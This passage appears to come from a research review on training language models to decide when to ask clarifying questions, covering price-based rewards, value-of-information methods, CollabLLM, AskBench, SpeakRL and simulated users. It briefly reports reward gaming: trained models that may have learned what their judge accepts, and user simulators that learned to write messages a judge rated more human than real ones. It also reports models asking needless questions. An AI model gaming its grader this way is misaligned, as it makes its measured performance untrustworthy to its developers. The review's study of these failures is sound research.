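| PACIFIC, clear | 71.52 | 68.85 | −2.67 |

On ambiguous AmbigQA queries, a question is worth asking only if its price is below 2 points, and zero is the only one of the three training prices that low. On PACIFIC, a question is worth up to 10.45 points, so it can be worth asking at a price of 2 but not at 20. The gap probably comes from the information available to the model. PACIFIC includes the company's table in the assistant's prompt, so the model can find the answer there once the user has specified the year or category. On AmbigQA, Gemma has to answer from memory, which often lacks the fact.

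Asking lowered accuracy on clear queries even when questions carried no penalty. A needless question gives the model another chance to make a mistake, and a model that can't tell clear queries from ambiguous ones will ask many needless questions. By the figures above, asking about every query without penalty would still raise accuracy on AmbigQA only if at least 65% of the queries were ambiguous. The break-even share on PACIFIC is 20%, but only 16% of the queries in Li and colleagues' test on that dataset were ambiguous. With that mix, a Gemma assistant that always asked would be slightly less accurate than one that never did.

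Reply length made little difference to the result on PACIFIC. Always asking earned 3.0 points more than always answering, almost exactly the gain of 10.45 minus the average price of 7.33. On AmbigQA, replies grew longer after a question, so always asking lost 11 points instead of about 5.

All these figures are averages over queries. A model can do better by asking only where the gain is larger than average, or by asking better questions.

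### What the training changed

The next table averages over all nine combinations of prices. The researchers kept only the AmbigQA questions for which language models agreed with the human labels on whether they were ambiguous, so the labels should be more reliable than in Su and Cardie's test.

| Dataset | Version of Gemma 2 9B | Reward, ambiguous | F1, ambiguous | Asks, ambiguous | Asks, clear |
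|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Given the prices in a prompt | −34.5 | 16.2 | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| AmbigQA | Also told to estimate each reward first | −20.1 | 16.4 | 53.9% | 48.3% |
| AmbigQA | Fine-tuned on direct answers | 3.6 | 16.4 | 8.7% | 2.3% |
| AmbigQA | Trained to respond to prices | 6.6 | 19.9 | 40.2% | 26.5% |
| PACIFIC | Given the prices in a prompt | 11.5 | 55.3 | 18.0% | 4.8% |
| PACIFIC | Also told to estimate each reward first | 33.0 | 50.0 | 16.5% | 4.9% |
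| PACIFIC | Fine-tuned on direct answers | 13.6 | 57.6 | 14.3% | 4.7% |
| PACIFIC | Trained to respond to prices | 54.3 | 65.7 | 42.9% | 20.6% |

On AmbigQA, the prompted model asked clarifying questions about clear queries almost as often as about ambiguous ones. After training, it asked about 26% of clear queries, down from 65%, and asked about ambiguous ones moderately more often. On PACIFIC, the prompted model asked too few questions, and training more than doubled the share of ambiguous queries it asked about.

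The prompted model's very low rewards on AmbigQA reflect its wordiness more than how it handled clarification. Even if it had asked about every query, questions could explain only 7 of the roughly 51 points it lost to penalties. The penalty is 5 points a word, so a fully correct reply of 20 words earns nothing. The version fine-tuned on direct answers is a fairer comparison because it had also learned to answer in a short format. The steerable model beat it by 3 points on ambiguous AmbigQA queries and by 0.4 on clear ones, which is within the margin of error. The gain is small, but there was little to gain because an average question is worth only 2 points on this dataset.

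On PACIFIC, that version did badly because it gave multiple answers to 45% of ambiguous queries. The best fixed strategy was to ask every time, which scored 45.5. The steerable model scored 54.3 while asking less than half as often. Part of the improvement came from better questions. In one example, a company's table lists "transition costs and project assets" under two categories, and a user asks in which year the figure was below 100 million. The prompted model asks what the user means by "less than 100 million", learns nothing, and gives the wrong year. The trained model asks which category the user means and answers correctly.

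As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 2 to 20, the trained model's share of AmbigQA conversations with a question fell from 54.8% to 42.7% to 18.3%. At prices that never appeared in training, it asked at rates between those for the neighbouring prices it had seen. This test varied the price of a question only while the price of words was at its highest. After training, two smaller models also asked less on PACIFIC as the price of a question rose. Gemma 2 2B's share fell from 35.4% to 12.2%, and that of Qwen 3 4B, which seldom asked whatever the price, fell from 6.3% to 2.5%.

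A model can ask fewer questions on average as the price rises and still drop the wrong ones. Berant and colleagues worked out which action sequence had the highest reward for each query at each price, then checked whether the model switched when it should. When the price of a question rose from 0 to 20, the model made the right switch in 45% of the AmbigQA cases that called for one and 62% of the PACIFIC cases. Of the switches it made, 49% were correct on AmbigQA and 58% on PACIFIC. It was much worse at switching to or from multi-answers when the price per word rose, making the right switch in only 9% of the AmbigQA cases that called for one and 14% of the PACIFIC cases.

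A version that always took the best sequence for each query would have earned 9 points more than the trained model on ambiguous AmbigQA queries and 11 more on PACIFIC, but it would have asked about as often, 36% and 43% of the time. So the model has learned roughly how often to ask at each price, and it could now improve mostly by choosing better which queries to ask about.

### Models that read a price without training

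A stronger model might be able to respond to the prices just by reading them in the prompt. Berant and colleagues gave their prompt to two of Google's Gemini models, and the table shows how often each one asked a clarifying question on AmbigQA.

| Model | Question free | Question costs 2 | Question costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |
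| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash responded in the wrong direction, asking twice as often at the highest price as when questions were free. Gemini 3 Flash responded in the right direction, but weakly. Both know far more than Gemma, and their F1 on ambiguous queries was higher (24.0 and 30.6, against 19.9), but their rewards were −15.4 and −19.9, against 6.6 for the trained model. Once again, most of the loss came from long replies. Gemini 3 Flash gave multi-answers in 58% of conversations even when each word cost 5 points. On clear queries, where there is less to decide, Gemini 2.5 Flash's knowledge won out and it earned 51.8, well above the trained model's 31.4. (The paper's own comparison with Gemini prints two of the trained model's scores in the wrong columns, so the scores here come from its main results.)

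Neither Gemini model is current, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), models could either answer a multiple-choice question or consult an expert for a stated deduction of points. This is the older kind of deferral, in which the expert supplies the answer instead of clarifying the question, but the arithmetic is the same. A right answer earned 1 point. In the harshest condition, consulting lost the model at least 1.5 points, so it scored lower with a correct expert answer than with its own wrong one. All seven models in the main experiment still consulted the expert, in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. In a wider comparison of 46 models, 16 did so more than half the time.

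Like Gemini 2.5 Flash, four of the seven models consulted the expert more often when the price rose from 0 to 0.1, by 12 to 14 percentage points, possibly because any mention of a price draws attention to the option. Telling the models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points deducted, raised consultation in five of the seven, by up to 23 percentage points. Nobody has tested whether this explains Gemini's behaviour.

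Robots that run on language models may have the same problem. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) raised the stated price of asking a person for help from 1 to 10, and no model adjusted its rate of asking properly. Qwen asked in every episode at every price, while Llama asked in only 19–29% of episodes, even at the price where asking was clearly worthwhile.

You et al. found a specific weakness behind the poor choices. Their models could identify the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But when they had to combine an expert's accuracy and price with their own accuracy to pick the better option, they were right only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. When given the two expected scores, they were right between 83.4% and 99.7% of the time. The models weren't allowed to write out their reasoning. Putting such scores into the prompt of a real question made the models' answers worse,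 so the calculation works better outside the model. Using a simple external rule to choose between the model's answer and the expert's earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than letting the models choose.

Fine-tuning helped their models too, cutting the points lost to bad choices by 59–87%. But it also made them less consistent. They more often made different decisions about two offers with the same expected score, such as a weaker expert at a low price and a better one at a higher price. Berant and colleagues' model might have a similar flaw. Its rate of asking falls smoothly as the price rises, but that doesn't show that it weighs the price correctly against the gain from asking.

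### Calculating the value at the time of use

The alternative to training is to have a program calculate the value of asking a question for each query. Dong and colleagues, who presented their method at the ACL conference in July 2026, use the value-of-information formula from the first section, with the language model supplying the estimates. The model writes candidate questions, five at a time in the guessing games, and predicts how a user with each possible intent would reply. It then re-estimates the probability of each intent given each predicted reply, and the program uses these estimates to calculate each question's net value. After the user replies to a question, the process repeats.

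Two games show how the value-of-information method differs from asking questions until the model reaches a set confidence level. In the high-stakes medical game, a rule that stopped at 90% confidence led to an incorrect diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. The patient had constipation, which the value-of-information method identified after thirteen. In the low-stakes animal game, the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions and correctly identified an alpaca at 55% confidence. The confidence rule led to the same answer after seventeen questions.

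The next table compares the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the price of a question rises, with those of the simple rule that did best at each price. Examples of simple rules are asking a fixed number of questions and using a confidence threshold.

| Price of a question | Best simple rule | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
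| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues highlight their method's advantage of 1.36 points at a price of 0.05, which they call a high-cost setting. At the two higher prices, their method lost. At 0.20 the best rule was never to ask, and the method scored about a point less than that. This shouldn't happen with accurate estimates, because the method asks only when the estimated benefit of a question exceeds its price. Gemini must have overestimated how much its questions would help. The researchers found that the models' probabilities matched reality reasonably well for animals and less well for diseases, where the stakes were ten times as high.

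The size of the advantage is also uncertain. A second table of results for the same model and game gives the method a score of 4.05, instead of 5.01, at a price of 0.05 per question. The best alternative scores 3.79 in that table, so the lead is only 0.26. With GPT-4.1 and a price of 0.01, the method beat every confidence threshold, but it scored 14.14, while the simplest rule, asking 20 questions about every animal and 10 about every patient, scored 14.40.

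Results on the other tasks were mixed. For flight recommendations, GPT-4.1 scored 0.35 with the method and 0.32 with the best fixed number of questions, and it asked about 1.5 questions instead of three or four. In online shopping, the method was no better than a well-chosen confidence threshold, but it doesn't need tuning.

Raising the price of a question from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the number of questions in every task, though sometimes only slightly. GPT-4.1's average fell from 11.8 questions per animal to 11.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 8.5 to 4.2. Not every model given a price in its prompt asks less when the price rises. Berant and colleagues consider their instruction to estimate each reward before acting a looser version of the same idea. On AmbigQA, that instruction raised Gemma's reward by 14 points but left it far below what the model would have received by never asking. Dong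 and colleagues' method has an easier task because it works with short lists of possible intents and replies. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same data.

### Asking first or being corrected later

A later method removes the restriction to short lists. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues have the model write several guesses at the user's intent in plain language, weight them by how well they fit the conversation, and simulate what would follow from each open-ended question. Their program, REVOIR, also compares asking a question with acting first and being corrected afterward, an option that most work on clarification leaves out.

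Suppose a guess is right with probability $p$, a question costs the user $c$, and correcting a wrong answer costs $d$. Asking always costs $c$, while guessing first costs $d$ only when the guess is wrong. If the user ends up with the right answer either way, guessing first is better when

$$(1-p)\,d<c$$

If the model has a 70% chance of guessing right, and a question and a correction each have a price of 20 points, guessing first loses 6 points on average and asking first loses 20. Asking first would be better only if the price of a correction were more than 67 points. The calculation assumes that the user notices the mistake, which is doubtful for the Louisville query, and that the mistake can be undone.

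REVOIR responded to this difference in tests with simulated users on ambiguous factual queries. It needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct a wrong answer than when its first answer was final. The total went up with every other method. Longer reasoning did not substitute for REVOIR, since GPT-5.4-mini, prompted to reason and then act, asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was above the low setting.

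The second test, ADAPT, had an agent prepare meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied 50–52%, about the same as an agent that asked constantly, while asking one eleventh as many questions. Calculating whether to ask can therefore work better than training a model to ask, at least when the training ignores the price of a question, as it did here. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues didn't test a model trained to respond to prices. Their method also has to simulate several questions, replies and answers before every decision, whereas a trained policy decides in a single pass.

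### What the price leaves out

Berant and colleagues allowed only one question because a query in their datasets usually has one ambiguous aspect. This limit works when the only question is "which year?" but not when a flight booking is missing several details. It also means the model doesn't have to decide when to stop asking. Ta and colleagues, who allow five questions, record how often a model reaches the limit without committing to an answer, which can hardly happen when the program permits only one question. REVOIR, like Dong and colleagues' method, can ask many questions but evaluates only the next one, so neither would account for the value of a series.

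The training also treats all readings of a query as equally likely, because the datasets don't record how often people mean each one. This makes asking seem more valuable than it would be in practice, as it did in Zhang and Choi's experiment. So a model trained this way would ask real users too often at a given price, even if it had learned the trade-off perfectly.

A correct answer earns 100 points whether it concerns a film or a drug dose, so the reward can reflect the stakes only through the prices. Since only the ratio between the price and the worth of the answer affects the decision, a developer could represent a query that matters ten times as much by dividing both prices by ten. But someone would have to decide that for each query, because the model can't. Dong and colleagues' method takes the worth of each outcome as a separate input, which a person also has to supply.

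Finally, someone has to set the price. Few users could say whether a question bothers them as much as losing 2 points of word overlap or 20, and the right number changes with their situation, such as when they are driving. Berant and colleagues take the prices as given and suggest that a future system could infer them from users' feedback or past choices. Dong and colleagues give every question the same price, though they note that the real effort of answering is harder to model. In REVOIR, the price depends on a message's length and is zero up to a word limit that the developer chooses. A short question about something private or hard to remember would therefore have a price of zero in REVOIR, and the same price as any other question under Berant and colleagues' reward.

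## Rewarding whole simulated conversations

Berant and colleagues' conversations contain at most one question. Writing an essay or a program with an assistant can take many turns, and an early question may prove useful only near the end. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each reply by simulating conversations that could follow it.

### Scoring a reply by what follows

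In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The assistant could write the code at once, guessing whether to convert everything to lower case and drop common words, or it could first ask about those choices. For each candidate reply $m$, a simulated user and an assistant model continue the conversation. The score of the reply is the average reward over the possible continuations $f$, where $h$ is the conversation so far:

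$$\text{score}(m)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R(h+m+f)\right]$$

In practice, the program averages three continuations of at most two turns each. The reward for a conversation has three parts:

$$R=\text{task success}-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1)+\text{engagement}$$

Task success is how well the result matches a reference, such as a target article or a correct answer. Tokens are the word pieces the user has to read and write. Engagement is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model gives for how well the assistant interacts with the user.

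The reward penalises questions only through the tokens they add. With the $\lambda$ used for coding and maths, 0.0005, a question and reply totalling 60 tokens reduce the reward by 0.03, or 3 points if a right answer is worth 100. The penalty also stops growing at 2,000 tokens, and the average maths conversation in the tests was longer than that. Under the published prompt, the engagement judge gives the top mark only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". The reward can therefore favour a question that doesn't improve the result.

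To create training data, GPT-4o played the assistant and GPT-4o-mini the user on 500 problems for each of three tasks. At every turn, the program scored several replies, paired a better one with a worse one, and continued from the better one. Llama 3.1 8B was first trained on these pairs with preference training, then on its own conversations with the simulated user. The table compares the trained model with the original and with a version prompted to ask questions.

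| Task | Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Similarity to the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents | Engagement | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Coding | Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Coding | Engagement | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths | Correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Maths | Engagement | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

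Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM beat the prompted model by 18.5% on task success and 46.3% on engagement, both in relative terms. In absolute terms, success rose by two to four points, and the gain in maths was eight problems out of 200. Engagement rose much more, as expected when the training rewards it. Conversations also became 8% to 18% shorter, so the higher engagement score didn't come from the model talking more.

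Looking ahead seems to help. On the document task, Wu and colleagues also tried a reward with the same three parts but no simulated continuation, and it did worse than the versions that simulated one, two or three turns ahead.

### Better collaboration and better asking

Only one of the CollabLLM tests measures whether the model asks at the right time. It gave the version trained on coding a set of questions about short passages, each labeled ambiguous or clear by annotators. The model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model. But it also asked more often when the question was clear, answering only 72.3% of those directly, down from 90.4%.

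The gap between the two asking rates widened from about 7 points to 25, so the model got better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. Its user might not notice the improvement, though. If a fifth of all questions were ambiguous, about 70% of the original model's clarifying questions would be needless, compared with 68% of CollabLLM's, and CollabLLM would ask three times as many.

The study with real users is more favourable. In it, 201 people each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants. Among those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. They also finished 10.4% faster than people using the original model and 15.6% faster than people using the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions.

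This is good evidence that people liked writing with CollabLLM, but weak evidence about clarifying questions. Everyone had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so a question might not have made the conversation any longer. The published results don't say how many questions each assistant asked. Some participants praised questions that gave them new ideas, which is different from finding out what they already wanted. One participant complained of having to repeat information.

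### A checklist of things to ask about

A developer can reward the clarifying question itself instead of waiting to see how the conversation turns out. *When and What to Ask* does this with AskBench, a set of 800 conversations made from ordinary test questions in maths, medicine, science and reasoning. A language model rewrites each test question in one of two ways.

The rewriting removes details from half of the conversations. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes a question about "a patient" with chest pain. In the other half, the details stay, but the user confidently states something false, for example that the diabetes drug metformin works by making the pancreas release more insulin. Each conversation comes with a rubric that lists the details the assistant must ask about or the false claims it must correct.

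The assistant has three turns and must answer on the last. Another model, Qwen3-30B, plays the user and reveals only what the assistant asks for. It also grades the answer and checks the rubric. Coverage is the share of answers the assistant gave after dealing with every point on the rubric. The benchmark counts a question as needless only if the assistant asks it once it has dealt with them all, so earlier pointless questions don't count.

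The researchers then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, one on missing details and one on false claims. The rewards for missing details are as follows.

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Answers | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about part of the list | +0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about the whole list | +1.0 |
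| Last | Answers correctly | +1.0 |
| Last | Answers incorrectly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

The model was trained only on incomplete or misleading queries, so it had no practice with queries that it should have answered immediately. The published formula also doesn't account for whether the user has already supplied a detail, so asking for it again would earn another 0.8. And if the program simply adds up the rewards for each turn, splitting the details across two questions earns 1.6, while asking about everything in one message earns 1.0.

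The next table shows the results. The prompt in the second row tells the model to question the user as an expert would, and the model in the third row imitates example conversations.

| Model | Missing details: accuracy | Coverage | Needless questions | False claims: accuracy | Coverage | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% | 44.3% | 18.8% | 0.8% |
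| With the expert prompt | 49.1% | 50.3% | 2.0% | – | – | – |
| After imitation | 42.5% | 57.9% | 11.1% | – | – | – |
| Trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% | 62.8% | 64.1% | 21.0% |
| Trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% | 54.8% | 89.4% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 74.9% | 2.5% |

Training on missing details nearly doubled accuracy on the missing-details half of the benchmark and more than tripled coverage, and the model asked few needless questions. The prompt alone, without training, could produce more than half of the accuracy gain.

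Training on false claims had a worse side effect. The model covered the whole list in 89.4% of conversations, but asked a needless question in roughly half of those. It also gave fewer right answers on the false-claims half of the benchmark than the model trained on missing details, despite covering the list more often. Higher coverage accounts for part of any rise in needless questions, because a model that rarely completes the list rarely has the chance to ask one too many. But it can't explain a rate of 46.3%, since Gemini completed the list in 74.9% of the same conversations and asked a needless question in only 2.5%.

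Gemini's results on missing details also show that a rubric can require questions the model doesn't need. Gemini answered 56.7% of the questions correctly but covered the whole list in only 12.4% of conversations, so at least 44% of the time it was right without learning everything on the list. Some details didn't affect the answer, and Gemini could guess others. The missing details still mattered overall, since Gemini scores about 93% on the complete questions. A rubric that is the same for every model doesn't account for these differences, because the value of a question depends on what the model would have done without the reply.

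Some of the trained models' gain may be unrelated to asking questions. On medical exam questions with no missing details, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 93.6% for one model and 99.2% for the other, compared with 94.3% for Gemini. Either the models got much better at answering, or they learned what their judge accepts, since the same judge gave the rewards in training and marked the tests. On the conversations with missing details, a different judge still ranked the trained model well above the original.

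The researchers also tested their models on separate requests that annotators had labelled vague or clear. Qwen answered every clear request directly before training, but only 62.5% or 50% of them afterwards, depending on the version. All the published rates for this test fit a sample of 17 vague requests and eight clear ones, so the drop is probably only three or four requests. Still, it is in the same direction as CollabLLM's result, and one would expect it from a model trained only on faulty queries.

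### Separate rewards for when and what to ask

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen2.5-7B to help users book hotels, restaurants and trains. Its reward is the sum of two scores, neither of which depends on the outcome. The first is for format. The model earns full marks if it writes its private reasoning and then a clarifying question, each between the right markers, and can earn partial marks for only one of them. The second comes from a judge model, which rates the question on qualities such as relevance, clarity and whether it moves the task forward.

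The judge's score is meant to teach the model what to ask, and the format reward is meant to teach it when to ask. But a reply must contain a question to earn the full format reward, so by itself that reward teaches the model to ask every time. Anything the model learns about when to ask has to come from the 25,000 training dialogues, which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote so that the task can't succeed without clarification.

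The table shows how often the assistant completed the simulated user's bookings, and in how many turns.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| After imitation | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| After preference training | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| After SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 44.1% | 6.3 |

The completion rate rose by 20.5 points although the training never rewarded completing a task, so rewarding good questions can improve outcomes. The separate rewards may not be necessary, however, because preference training did about as well. Its pairs contrasted successful dialogues containing clarifying questions with failed ones in which the assistant never asked any.

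The shorter conversations suggest that the model wasn't asking far too many questions, at least in this test. But the test goals came from the same collection of dialogues as the training data, and Acikgoz and colleagues don't report how often the model asked unnecessary questions, which they acknowledge their reward doesn't penalize. In their samples from late in training, the model reasons that it should confirm the user's travel plans to avoid mix-ups, and such checks could easily become routine.

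### What each reward gives credit for

If a relevant question wouldn't change the answer, a reward based only on the final answer gives the model no reason to ask it. A rubric that lists the detail it asks about, or a judge that scores its wording highly, still rewards the question, which can lead to over-asking.

Rewarding only the outcome has the opposite weakness, because a good question often earns no reward. If a model can solve only one problem in five even after the user has explained everything, four out of five good questions end in failure and score no better than useless ones. On CollabLLM's coding task, the pass rate was only 13% after training. In most of those conversations task success is zero whatever the model asks, so differences in reward between replies come from length and the engagement judge's score. A rubric or judge gives useful feedback even when the final answer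 is wrong. Li and colleagues' bonus for asking about ambiguous queries served the same purpose.

It is probably safest to reward the outcome, give some credit for relevant questions, subtract a penalty for each question, and include plenty of queries that need no question. None of the three methods does all of this. CollabLLM comes closest, but its penalty is tiny and its engagement score counteracts it.

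The problem also occurs outside small experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on customer-service and personal-assistant tasks, some of which required it to ask a simulated user for more information. The developers then noticed the model asking unnecessary follow-up and clarifying questions in unrelated conversations. They added two graders, one to penalize superfluous content, including follow-up questions, and another to penalize asking for clarification when the model should have answered. They set the strength of each penalty by how well the grader agreed with human labels, and the unwanted questions became less common.

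Penalties can also make a model ask too few questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), the reward function subtracted a penalty for each question, and in one training run the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end of that run, it answered after a single question in 84% of the conversations that needed two or three. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that training with simulated users can also produce agents that act without asking for confirmation.

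### How simulated users differ from people

All of these rewards depend on the simulated user's replies. CollabLLM gives its simulated user the finished article that the assistant is supposed to help write. It prompts this user to be vague at first and make occasional mistakes, but to provide the necessary information when the assistant asks for it. AskBench gives its simulated user every missing detail.

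Zhou and colleagues measured how simulated users differ from people on airline and shopping tasks in which a customer needs help from an AI agent. They gave the same 165 tasks to real people and to 31 language models acting as the customer. The table compares the people with GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
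| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers tended to volunteer details such as names and order numbers at the start, while people often began with a brief request for help. Simulated customers also made fewer accusations when something went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. An agent that practises with such customers has fewer missing details to ask about and gets little experience with annoyed customers. The people in this study were paid to play a customer, so genuine customers might differ even more from simulated ones.

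Simulated users can express too much uncertainty or too little. GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear, while a smaller model built to simulate users hardly hedged at all. Better prompting didn't solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini about the differences they had found between simulated and real users, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

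Success was also hard to measure. The benchmark's automatic check compares the final state of the company's database with the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Any errors in the check would carry over into a reward based on it. Later audits found mistakes in the tasks themselves, which may explain some of the disagreement.

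In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran shopping tasks from the same benchmark with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users made moderately difficult tasks look easier than they were and the hardest ones look even harder. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A model trained with simulated users might therefore learn to ask questions in a way that suits some groups better than others.

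But some evidence suggests that simulated users can be hard to tell from real ones. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Simulated users whose messages look real may still differ from real users in how much they know or how long they will put up with questions.

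### Whether the difference matters for training

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, several times, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a larger Qwen model prompted to role-play a person, which is the usual approach. Another was the same larger model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

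Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score in simulation from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Then 283 people did writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, so the large gain in simulation did not carry over to real users. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time.

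Improving the role-playing prompt helped, but less than fine-tuning the simulated user. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Giving the role-playing user a personality, such as impatience, raised this to 61.3%, while training with the fine-tuned user instead gave 68.4%. Using a larger model for the role-play brought no clear gain, but using a larger fine-tuned model did.

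These results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, whose assistant also practised with a role-playing user but still pleased real writers. Suh and colleagues modelled their human study on that one. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues' model, CollabLLM, was larger and had practised on documents, much like the study's writing tasks, while Suh and colleagues trained on general conversation. Neither team measured clarifying questions in its human study, so it is unclear how much a more realistic simulated user would improve a model's decisions about when to ask.

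### Training simulators to pass for people

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator to write messages that a judge can't tell from a real user's. The simulator, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, sees some of a person's past messages and the current conversation, then writes that person's next message. A much larger model compares it with what the person actually wrote and gives a score $s$ from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means that the real message looks far more likely to be the human one, 7 means that the simulated message does, and 4 is a tie. The reward is

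$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

so the simulator gains nothing from raising the score above 5. The researchers set this limit because earlier versions had learned to write messages that the judge found more human than the real ones.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real message from each pair. In chatbot conversations, people chose the simulated message 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a version trained only to imitate real messages. In Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%. People could no longer reliably pick out the real messages, but 57% is significantly more than half, so the simulator had again become slightly too convincing despite the limit.

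To be useful for training a model to clarify, a simulated user's replies have to convey what that user wants as well as sound human. In one of the chat tests, the simulator's messages scored only about 5 out of 100 for similarity to what the real user had said. This is partly because people could say many different things next, but it means the simulator learned a person's manner better than their intentions. When the chat-trained simulator played users with practical tasks, its human-likeness score fell to 3.9, just below a tie. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether those users achieved their goals, and didn't train an assistant with the simulator.

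*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer training signal. A judge writes criticism of each simulated message, the simulator tries again, and both attempts are used to train it. On one test of user simulation, the paper's 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.93, compared with 0.86 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.58 for GPT-5.4.

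*MIMESIS* (2026) comes closer to what clarification training needs. It trains a simulator to behave in 13 difficult ways, such as changing requirements partway through, hiding the standards the user will judge the result by, and not cooperating with clarifying questions. The simulator must still stay consistent with the facts of the scenario, so it can withhold only information the user would have. Pranav M R and colleagues tested their simulator-trained assistants more directly, with real users, and measured both the quality of the output and the burden of the questions.

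## Learning which missing details to ask about

People who ask an image generator for a picture leave out most of what the picture will contain. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and the table question is better if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes an earlier image-generation system that also asked users questions, but its designers controlled the questioning with prompts and hand-written rules. Pranav M R and colleagues instead trained a language model to ask, by hiding details and rewarding the model for recovering them.

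### Hiding details from a full description

The data comes from DOCCI, a collection of photographs with very detailed human-written descriptions. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, splits each description into individual details. It gives each detail an importance weight from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is a tree present in the scene?" The researchers started with 2,000 descriptions and kept the 479 that had at least 20 details. They used 290 for training, 111 for choosing among saved versions of the trained model and 78 for testing.

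For each description, the program draws a number $k$ between 1 and 15 and hides that many details, favouring important ones. Gemini then rewrites the rest as a request of one to three sentences. One test request describes a yellow caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It leaves out eight details, including that the sign shows a black horse and buggy facing right and that the sky is blue.

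The assistant sees only the request, not how many details are missing. Gemini also plays the user, with the full description in its prompt and instructions to answer only what the assistant asked, in one or two short sentences. If a question covers several things, Gemini should answer the most relevant one, and if a question is completely open, it should tell the assistant to be specific.

A simulated user that is too generous can teach an agent to ask generic questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent quickly learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, because the cooperative simulated user revealed another piece of the hidden goal each time. This habit was useless on harder tasks that required precise questions, so the researchers switched to training with a stricter simulated user.

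After the questions, the assistant writes a description of the image, which its prompt limits to 100–180 words. An image generator can turn the description into a picture, but the training reward depends only on the text.

### The share of hidden details recovered

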